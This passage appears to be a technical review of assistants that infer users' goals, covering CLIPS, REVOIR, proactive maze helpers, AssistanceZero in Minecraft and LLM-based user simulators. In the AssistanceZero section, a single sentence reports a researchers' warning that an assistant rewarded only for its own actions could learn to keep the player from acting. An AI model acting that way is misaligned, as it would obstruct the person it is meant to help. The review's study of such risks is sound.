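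Large language models could propose goals in far more settings, but some stick with their first guesses even as they see more actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave several models about 20 candidate goals in a block-stacking task. GPT-4o included the true goal among its top choices 44% of the time after seeing a tenth of the actions, and 41% after seeing all of them. Over the same range, a simple method that counts the steps each goal requires improved from 44% to 100%. Two other language models also improved, GPT-5.4 from 53% to 77% and GPT-OSS-20B from 63% to 99%. The language models' early scores overstate their accuracy because the models often named five or more goals as equally likely.

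A robot can also ask the user about their goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose dishes from a cook's actions and a stated preference such as "sweet and healthy". In simulated cooking, the model's first choice was right 57.5% of the time. When the robot could ask questions, about two per meal, this rose to 75–79%, depending on the language model. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds about the dish.

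## The doors-and-keys assistant: combining actions, instructions and questions

Users often tell an assistant what to do without being asked, but they leave out whatever seems obvious from the situation. Someone carrying a box who says "Can you hold that door?" means the door ahead, though the words could equally refer to the one behind them. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that treats such instructions as further evidence about the user's plan. Their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), extends sequential inverse plan search to two players and to speech.

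### Planning for two and voicing part of the plan

The main test world is a two-player version of the gem maze, adapted from *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023). The user wants one of four gems. The robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. Each key works only once, on a door of its own colour.

In a full assistance game, each player may have to reason about what the other expects them to do, and so on without end. CLIPS avoids this by assuming that the user plans for both players and expects the robot to play its part:

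1. The user has a goal, and every goal is equally likely beforehand.
2. The user works out a joint plan $\pi$ for reaching it, with a Boltzmann choice over the two players' combined actions.
3. When the user speaks, they look ahead along the plan, pick out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and choose up to three of them at random. This is the command $c$.
4. The user puts the command into words $u$.

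The robot runs this backwards. A language model supplies $P(u \mid c)$, the probability of the actual sentence for each possible command. The weight of each goal and plan then changes, in outline, by

$$w_t \propto w_{t-1}\; P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; \sum_c P(u_t \mid c)\, P(c \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where the sum applies only when the user speaks. The language model never has to guess the goal or find a route. It only judges how someone who wanted a red key would ask for it.

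The update leaves out the robot's own actions, although the joint plan includes them. Suppose the robot would wait with probability 0.2 per turn under a plan that needs its help and 0.8 under one that doesn't. If it waited for three turns and counted this as evidence, it would favour the second plan by 64 to 1 and conclude that the user needs no help just because it had waited.

### One request, from prior to action

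In one test problem, the user asks for "the red key" when three red keys are available. The robot initially assigns each gem a probability of 0.25, as in the original. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Gem | Prior | Probability of the user's steps | Probability of the user's words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.816** |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.136 |
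| Blue | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.041 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The assistant can single out the yellow gem only by combining the words with the steps. The words alone would leave yellow and red tied at 0.48, and the steps alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 0.43.

The robot now ignores any goal with a weight below 0.02, which removes green. For each action it could take, it averages the remaining cost over the other goals, then chooses the action with the lowest average. Fern and colleagues' assistant did much the same. Picking up a key costs the user 5 and the robot 1, waiting costs 0.6, and most other actions cost 1 or 2. The robot considers four sets of costs, in case the user wants to do less of the work.

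Suppose that fetching Key 2 would leave a total cost of 10 if the goal is yellow, 16 if it is red and 14 if it is blue. For Key 1, the costs are 18, 10 and 14. Weighted by the probability of each goal, the average cost is 11.0 for Key 2 and 16.7 for Key 1, so the robot fetches Key 2, as CLIPS did in the real problem. An assistant that used only the words might have brought any of the three keys.

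CLIPS can also do more than the user asked. In another problem, the user asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot brings both.

### Results in the maze and the household

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the user puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that it should bring three of each. In the table, "help found" is the share of the right keys, doors or household items that each method chose.

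| Method | Maze: probability of true goal | Maze: help found | Household: probability of true goal | Household: help found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | **0.74** | **0.97** | **0.63** | **1.00** |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 0.54 | – | 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – | – |

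With the other planning methods, the pair took 26% to 68% longer to reach the goal in the maze. CLIPS's goal inferences correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 people.

The researchers wrote these problems to be ambiguous, which favours a method that combines two kinds of evidence. The actions-only robot also had to stop learning once the user had spoken. When it could keep learning as the user moved, the help it found in the maze rose from 0.40 to 0.90. Much of the benefit of the user's words therefore came from letting the robot help sooner. The tests used a simulated user who followed a sensible plan, and the researchers decided by hand which actions a user would mention.

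The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave a preview version from November 2023 a picture of the maze and no worked examples, and it named keys that weren't there. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, gave later models unclear instructions in the same kind of maze. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 people, who had seen only two. GPT-4V's score is therefore weak evidence of how a current language model would do without CLIPS's planner.

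### When a question is worth its cost

CLIPS never asks what the user meant. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) presents a GPT-4 agent for the same mazes that asks for clarification whenever it classes an instruction as ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to carry out. This rule doesn't account for whether the answer would be worth the interruption.

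Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make that comparison explicitly. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose possible meanings of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. For each meaning, it simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks only if

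$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting after the answer}] - \text{cost of question and answer} > \text{value of acting now}$$

Suppose someone asks for a hot drink, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to tea and 0.3 to coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. Asking which drink the person wants and getting an answer reduces that value by 0.05. Making tea immediately has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has a value of 0.95, so the assistant should ask.

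The answer changes if the user can send back a wrong drink. If a correction also reduces the reward by 0.05, acting now is worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.985$, and the assistant should make tea without asking. If a wrong drink reduces the reward by a further 0.2, acting is worth only 0.925 and asking is better again.

A question can also reveal the user's goal and still be useless. If the helper can only fill the kettle, it gains nothing by asking whether the water is for tea or eggs. Many assistants choose questions based on how much uncertainty each would remove, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that does this, for comparison.

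They first tested REVOIR and the uncertainty-reducing version on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR reached 0.540 with about three questions per conversation, while the uncertainty-reducing version needed more than five to reach the same score. Even an assistant that had the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619.

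When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions. At one setting, the average fell from 5.2 questions to 2.4 questions and 1.2 corrections. The combined total fell at every setting except the one with the tightest word limits, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

An assistant that acts first and relies on the user to correct it may be riskier with real people than with a simulated user, because real people might never object to its mistakes. When human annotators reviewed 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, they accepted 10, including some that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

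In the second test, the assistant had to cook for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, and asked an eleventh as many questions as that assistant. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it will undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one.

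### When to step in

A helper can't keep questioning a busy worker. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a helper that infers the user's goal only by watching. The user crosses a grid of locked rooms to reach one of several goals, and the helper, which can pass through walls, fetches keys and opens doors.

The helper first infers which subtask the user is heading for, such as fetching a particular key. It gives less weight to subtasks for which the user's moves would be a detour. It then infers the goal from how well each subtask fits a short route to each possible goal. The user may change plans whenever someone takes a key or opens a door, so the helper then uses its current belief as the new prior and starts the comparison again.

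To decide what to do, it calculates the expected saving from each subtask $c$ that it could complete:

$$\sum_g P(g \mid \text{observations})\,\big(C_g - C_g^{\,c}\big)$$

$C_g$ is the user's current cost of reaching goal $g$, and $C_g^{\,c}$ is the cost after the helper has done $c$. In Shen and colleagues' example, the user wants the red goal, which takes 17 steps to reach without help. After the user's first few steps towards the blue key, the probability the helper assigns to the red goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.8. Opening the blue door shortens the route by 6 steps, to 11.

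Suppose that opening the red door would instead save 8 steps on the way to the green goal. If the two goals are equally likely, the red door has an expected saving of 4 steps and the blue door 3. If the probability of the red goal is 0.8, the figures are 1.6 and 4.8. The helper switches from the red door to the blue door when its belief in the red goal passes 0.57. It starts on the door with the higher expected saving before it is sure of the goal, and switches if new evidence favors the other door.

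Shen and colleagues tested this on 500 mazes with two to six possible goals, where the user alone needed 40 steps on average:

| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| Keeps updating its belief | **13.7** |
| Commits once one goal passes a threshold | 12.0 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 |
| Commits after six moves | 9.9 |
| Opens the nearest door with the nearest key | 4.1 |

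Most of the saving came from choosing doors that help on average, since a helper that learned nothing about the goal still saved 10.1 steps. The threshold in this test was also very low, at 0.05 above an equal share. With six goals, the helper committed to a goal once its probability reached 0.22 and never reconsidered. A higher threshold would probably cause fewer mistakes but delay the help, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

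When half of the user's moves were random, the updating helper reduced the average number of steps from 144 to 76, compared with 78 for the helper that ignored behaviour. The updating helper did best at every noise level except one.

Human helpers are more hesitant than Shen and colleagues' helper. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people move coloured blocks towards a goal that only one of them knew. The helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns, then passed less often as they saw more moves. One of the paper's models reproduces this caution by making a pass more likely when the two most probable goals are close in probability. Waiting makes sense if somebody would have to undo a wrong move. Shen and colleagues' helper has little reason to wait, because its decision rule leaves out the helper's own effort and the value of learning more.

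### Steps the user expects but never states

People also leave out things they think are bound to happen. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist believes every route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, which they want to see, so they don't mention it. The robot knows about the metro and would take them underground.

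Tulli and colleagues call a place that lies on every route to the goal a *bottleneck*. Their robot starts with a set of models of what the user might believe about the world, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats them all as possible unstated subgoals. To test a place, it penalizes visits to it by more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, that plan reaches the goal without visiting the place, so the place isn't a bottleneck.

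The robot then looks for a plan that passes through every candidate. If it finds one, it follows the plan without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks first about places it can't visit on the way at all, because no plan is safe until the user says whether they matter.

Suppose the robot can take the tourist across the river or through the centre, but not both. It asks about the river first. If the tourist doesn't care about the river, the robot goes through the centre without a second question. If the tourist is equally likely to want or not want each place, this takes 1.5 questions on average instead of two.

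In simulated mazes with 64 states, a robot using the method asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, both robots averaged 3.2. The method is slow, since finding which combinations of places the robot could visit took about five minutes even in these small worlds.

In a study with 54 people, 68.5% said they would rather buy a robot that asked one targeted question than one that asked about everything. The second robot asked 22 questions in the museum scenario and 5 in the coffee-making scenario. The preference was clear in the museum scenario, but in the coffee-making scenario it could have been due to chance.

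The method also assumes that users always answer correctly, but participants' answers matched the best course of action only 68.1% of the time. It penalizes questions far more heavily than detours, so it may lead a tourist across a river they don't care about when a short question would have avoided the walk.

### Where the goals come from

| Assistant | Source of the user's goal | Source of the steps towards it |
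|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | An equal chance for each listed goal | A joint plan for user and robot |
| REVOIR | A random draw, with candidates from a language model | The assistant, since the user delegates the work |
| Shen and colleagues | An equal chance for each listed goal | The shortest sequence of subtasks |
| Tulli and colleagues | The user states it | Whatever the user believes is unavoidable, if they also want it |

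None of these assistants models why the user wants the gem, the answer or the museum, and in all of them the goal stays fixed. In CLIPS and in Shen and colleagues' helper, a hand-written planner replaces the goal-selection model. The planner takes the situation into account, so both assistants predict that a user will skip the key if the door is already open.

Tulli and colleagues' robot is the only one whose inferences depend on a user's mistaken beliefs. The tourist's mistaken beliefs explain why they don't mention the centre, but not why they want to see it. "Subgoal" is a slightly loose term here, as in the maze experiments, because the tourist wants to see the centre for its own sake.

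### Committing too early

An assistant that settles on one subgoal too soon can do more harm than one that does nothing. In the gem maze, a robot that opens the wrong door can leave the user unable to reach the gem.

In one problem of this kind from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the user asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. A version of the robot that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its beliefs, opened Door 2 66% of the time. CLIPS opened Door 3 because it averages costs over the possible goals. If blue has a probability of 0.66 and green 0.34, Door 2 is the better choice only if the cost it saves when the goal is blue is more than about half the cost of losing the green gem when the goal is green.

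Averaging leaves out any goal with a weight below 0.02, however much the user would lose if it were the true goal. It also fails when the robot gives a high weight to the wrong goal. In one maze problem, the user's moves were a poor way to reach their goal, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal from them. It then carried out the wrong plan, while the version that picked goals at random sometimes helped.

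Shen and colleagues guard against early commitment by letting the helper update its guess about the user's goal. In one of their mazes, the route to the red goal passes close to the green one, so a helper that commits early guesses green and doesn't open the last door. A helper that keeps updating can recover, but only if its earlier actions did no lasting damage. The payoff rule doesn't directly guard against such damage, because when an action would lengthen the user's route to a goal, the rule searches for a later saving that the action might lead to and doesn't subtract the loss.

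Tulli and colleagues' method prevents the robot from reaching the stated goal by a plan that skips something else the user wanted. If the candidate models include the user's real beliefs and the answers are right, the robot either finds a plan that includes every unstated subgoal or establishes that no such plan exists.

A question is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo. In the hot drink example, a modest penalty for mistakes was enough to make asking worthwhile. REVOIR can't yet take full advantage of this in a household, because it asks all its questions before it starts work. Ideally, a kitchen assistant would fetch cups on its best guess, since it can put them back, but ask before it breaks the last two eggs.

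## Assistants trained on randomly drawn goals: Minecraft houses and simulated chat users

Most of the assistants described so far chose from a short list of goals and relied on a hand-written planner. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network, AssistanceZero, to help when there were far too many possible goals to list. It practised with a simulated person who received a randomly drawn goal at the start of each session. Developers now train chat assistants in much the same way, with a language model simulating the user.

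### The building game

The player and the assistant share a Minecraft world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and build a house whose plan only the player can see. Each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about $10^{400}$.

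Some kinds of help need little knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the player has outlined it. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. The assistant built nothing useful. If 30% of the empty spots should eventually hold a block, an assistant that fills a random spot with a random one of the nine solid block types is right about 3% of the time and loses 0.93 points per attempt on average. Doing nothing loses no points, so PPO learns to stay idle before it learns to interpret the player's moves. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could teach an assistant to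 keep the player from acting.

### Predicting the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. Its network remembers the moves so far and has four outputs: the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house, the probability of each possible next move by the player, a list of promising actions for the assistant, and the total reward to expect from here on. A tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these outputs to choose an action:

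1. From the current history $h$, pick the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

2. Draw the player's move from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Repeat from the new state until the search reaches a history it hasn't tried before, then use the network's estimate of the remaining reward to update the averages along the way.
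5. After many such simulations, favour the action that the search tried most often.

In the formula, $Q$ is the average result of an action so far, $\pi$ is the probability the network initially assigns to it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours actions with a high $\pi$ that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ controls how much weight that term gets.

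Suppose the network gives a location a probability of 0.7 of being oak, 0.2 of being stone and 0.1 of being air. The expected reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ for placing oak there and $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for placing stone. If the player then lays more oak next to that location and the probability of oak rises to 0.9, the expected reward for placing oak rises to 0.8. The search can compare placing a block there now with building somewhere more certain first and coming back.

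During training, the network learns to predict the house from the moves, with the real house as the correct answer. It learns to approximate the result of Bayes' rule without applying the rule itself, with the training houses as its goal prior and the simulated player as its action model. The network also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised it for straying from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test, and without memory of past moves, it contributed nothing.

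The main test used 1,000 episodes with houses the assistant had not seen in training. The simulated player alone completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the two together completed 80%, and the player needed 158 placements and removals. The assistant built 27% of the house. It did as well with the search switched off, so the search is useful mainly for training.

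### Eight models of the player

Those 158 actions come from a simulated player, and a poor simulation could produce an assistant that is useless to people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models. Two are trained with reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. Three imitate recordings of five people, who built 18 houses in total, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. The last three use piKL, which adds tree search to an imitation model so that the simulated player looks for rewarding actions among those a person would be likely to take.

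The prediction error in the table is the cross-entropy with real people's moves, where lower is better.

| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all recordings | **1.89** | **1.99** | 41% |
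| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | **75%** |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

If these are natural logarithms, the last piKL model typically assigned a probability of 0.14 to a person's actual move. The PPO model assigned it about 1 in 200,000, a tenth of the probability from guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions. This is a bad result for the Boltzmann-rational action model, which the PPO player approximates, though a version with a lower $\beta$ would have put less probability on the wrong moves.

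The imitation models predict single moves well but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate until the simulated player is in a situation that no recording covers. Adding search makes the predictions slightly less accurate but brings the pace close to that of real people. The pace is this close partly because the researchers chose the search setting that made it so.

They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and PPO and AlphaZero the worst. An assistant that has only practised with perfect builders has little experience of how people build. With the piKL model trained on all recordings, the final assistant cut the simulated player's actions from 245 to 179.

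The imitation results suggest that people had smaller goals within the house. The best imitation model gave a person's move a typical probability of 0.15, but only 0.09 without the person's previous move as input. If the state of the house and the final plan determined what people did next, the previous move would not improve the predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory helps the model infer how skilled a player is. Memory could also help the model infer a subgoal, since someone who has just laid a block in the north wall will probably lay another. The network may have learned something like a goal-selection model without representing one separately.

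### Sixteen people with blueprints

In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a fine-tuned assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

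The fine-tuned assistant was a weak baseline. It first learned to predict a simulated player's moves in 10,000 episodes, then to imitate the human expert from only nine assisted sessions. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero makes good use of very little human data, but not that imitation would still perform worse with thousands of expert sessions.

The program picked a house at random and showed it to participants as translucent blocks to fill in. The houses came from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked, so they reflect the choices of those earlier builders rather than the participants. The experiment therefore compares models of how people pursue a goal but provides no evidence about how they choose one.

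Players given a blueprint also have no reason to change the plan. Someone designing their own house might see the assistant's flat roof and decide to keep it, or give up on the second floor. If they break a block, they may be correcting a mistake or may have changed their mind. AssistanceZero was trained only with players whose plans never changed, so it would probably treat both as corrections.

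### Guarantees when preferences change

In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where the hidden preference can change, the person sees the preference $\theta^{(t)}$ in round $t$ and acts, and the assistant then responds to that action. The researchers compare the total reward with that of the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight. One rule, $\pi_H$, gives the person's action for each preference, and the other, $\pi_A$, gives the assistant's response to each action. The shortfall, or regret, after $T$ rounds is

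$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward they actually received in round $t$. The factor in front is about 0.63, so the pair only has to keep up with 63% of the best possible total. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

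There are too many pairs of rules to try. Ten preferences, five human actions and ten responses already give about a trillion. The researchers avoid trying every pair by using the fact that extra responses bring diminishing returns. If the assistant can already make tea and coffee on request, learning to make cocoa helps only on the days when neither would do.

Their algorithms keep the regret to the order of $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. Someone who used the assistant ten times a day would take nearly three years to reach 10,000 rounds.

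The preferences can follow any pattern, not just a random draw, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the person wants next. This rules out ordinary cases, such as a person who decides to bake something to go with the tea because it came early. If preferences can react to earlier rounds, there are proven fundamental limits to what any assistant can learn.

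The guarantee also doesn't account for foresight, because it compares the assistant with fixed rules that respond only to the current action. If someone alternates strictly between tea and coffee, for example, a good assistant could start on the right drink before they ask. The person, like the assistant, also has to follow an algorithm. The person's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, so that the assistant has time to learn its part.

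### Chat users with assembled goals

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chat assistant in the same way. Messages replace moves, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. The goals would come from a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done.

Designers of simulated users often put such descriptions together from parts. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, built 150 test goals for simulated customers of a travel service in these steps:

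1. Pick an entry from a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions, such as a swimming pool.
2. Randomly choose some of its properties as requirements (in the east, moderately priced) and others as questions to ask (address, phone number).
3. Have a language model write this up as a task. Make some tasks impossible, and some conditional on what the customer finds.
4. Draw one of about 50 user profiles and one of about 50 rules of behaviour, such as always asking the agent to repeat the booking details.
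5. Combine the profile and the rule with several tasks, and check the result by hand.

One of the profiles is a travel blogger who writes about food and festivals in Southeast Asia. Her profile doesn't make any task more likely than another, so she is as likely as any other user to be assigned the task of finding the swimming pool. Her goal still has layers, since each task has its own requirements and preferences. An assistant trained on such users would learn that information about a person doesn't help predict what they will ask for.

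Simulated users also fail to stick to their goals. Mehri and colleagues found that language models failed on 10–40% of the parts of their goals, for example by asking to return two items when they should have returned one and exchanged the other. Giving the simulator an updated record of its progress before each message helped, and further training on such records helped more. The largest improvement raised the share of parts they followed from 61% to 75%. The figures are least certain for the parts that were rules of behaviour, because the language model that scored the conversations agreed with human annotators on these only 73% of the time.

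This drift can train an assistant to doubt users when it should believe them. If the simulated user was supposed to insist on a refund but accepts store credit, a judge that checks the original goal will penalize the assistant for believing the user. But real customers sometimes settle for store credit, so a simulator that never gives way would be unrealistic too.

### Simulated customers and real ones

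*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people who took the simulator's place on the same 165 tasks in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. An index from 0 to 100 measures how closely each simulator matches the people on four kinds of behaviour, how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. For instance, if people were polite in 20% of messages and a simulator in 60%, the simulator would score $2 \times 20 / (20 + 60) = 50\%$ on that measure.

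The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people.

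The people in this study were also acting out assigned goals. Someone assigned the goal of flying from New York to Seattle may be more or less tolerant than someone who has to be there on Monday. The gap between simulators and actual customers could therefore be larger than the index suggests, and the study can't measure differences in which goals people bring.

### Whether simulators help train assistants

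If a simulator is meant for training assistants, resembling people matters only so far as it makes the assistants better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and compared the results. For the goals, they had a language model summarise what each user wanted in conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The simulated user and the judges saw this summary, but the assistant didn't, much as in an assistance game.

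Three simulators were language models prompted to play a user, with increasing amounts of realistic detail. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on the users' side of the real conversations. The table shows how the trained assistants performed on WildBench, a set of real requests that the researchers kept out of training, and in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator.

| Simulator used for training | Wins against the original assistant | Checklist items satisfied | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
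|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% | 60.9 |
| Role-play from the goal alone | 55.4% | 53.6% | 72.9 |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% | 78.2 |
| Role-play with a random persona | 61.3% | 57.7% | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | **68.4%** | **61.5%** | **82.5** |

The assistant in the second row scored 88.5 with its own training partner, so much of what it had learned applied only to that partner. A larger model didn't make role-play significantly more useful, but it improved the fine-tuned simulator, raising the win rate to 75%.

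In a study of 283 people that covered only writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-play simulator to the original assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no measurable benefit. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised this to 58.1%, a modest gain. On WildBench, the choice between these two simulators made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

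These results seem to conflict with the index that Zhou and colleagues use. On that index, UserLM-8B, a simulator also fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored only 62.0, well below many role-playing models. Both findings could be right, since customer service and open conversation are different settings. But a designer who picked the simulator with the highest score could easily end up with a worse assistant.

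Participants in Suh and colleagues' study picked a writing goal from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, so they could write about something familiar. Choosing a goal this way is closer to real use than following a house blueprint, but the experiment doesn't show what realistic goals contribute, because all the simulators received goals from the same logs. The differences between simulators come from how the simulated users pursued and expressed their goals.

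### Goals reconstructed from conversations

Logs record what people typed, but their goals have to be inferred. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 21.4 million interactions and used a language model to write a profile and a goal for conversations that lacked them. They gave the model only the first 60% of each conversation so that the description couldn't reveal how it ended. The description will therefore also miss any goal that the person reveals or adopts after that point.

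To test whether such descriptions help, the researchers trained a small version without them. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13% higher than that of the version trained with them (8.30 versus 7.35). Part of this gap may arise because the researchers tested both versions with descriptions, which the second version had never seen in training. They also removed profiles, roles and goals together, so it is unknown how much the goals alone helped.

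The full simulator scored 93.2 on the part of the τ-bench index that measures reactions to the agent's errors, against 93.5 for real people. An assistant trained with it might get more realistic complaints, but the comparison does not test whether the assistant would encounter realistic goals.

### Goals that fit the person and the moment

Other simulators tie the goal to the user. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who receive a business call, so the agent speaks first. Each simulated person has a fixed background and personality. On the first turn, the simulator writes a list of main and secondary concerns that suit the person and the call, then keeps to it. The person's trust and patience can change during the call.

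The larger of their two models scored 57.5 for pursuing its goals over whole conversations, compared with 46.9 for the best rival. But the researchers had also trained it to reason before it speaks and to resist manipulation, so the score doesn't show whether writing its own goals helped.

A simulated user can also change plans partway through a task. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an assistant watches a simulated person cook and gives advice. The user has one of 81 possible personas, which differ in skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. When the task reaches a chosen point, the program can make the user forget a step, alter the recipe or start a side task. The program inserts these changes to test the assistant, so the user has no reason for them. An assistant could learn to notice that the user has stopped making the soup, but not to predict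 this from a reason such as a guest's celery allergy.

After brief training with one simulated user, a small assistant's on-time task completion rate rose by 8.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.3 points in a separate evaluation where a newer language model played the user. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but the smaller gain fits Suh and colleagues' finding that assistants partly adapt to their training partner.

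*LifeSim* comes closest to a goal-selection model. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, simulate a user's life as a series of places and times taken from real movement records. At each point, a language model uses the person's profile, recent experiences, location and the weather to suggest what might be happening. The program retrieves nine candidate goals that fit, removes any that make no sense in the situation and ranks the rest. It then draws one with probability

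$$P(g_i) = \frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_k e^{-r_k}}$$

where $r_i$ is the goal's rank. If all nine remain, the first has a probability of 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09. The language model supplies the ranking, the designers wrote the formula, and the final draw is random.

Using only ranks loses some information. If someone at home with a visitor is almost equally likely to make tea or coffee, the program still assigns the first-ranked drink 2.7 times the probability of the second. The timing model is even cruder. A new event begins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta T})$, where $\Delta T$ is the time since the last one, so the probability is never below one half and doesn't depend on whether the person has finished what they were doing.

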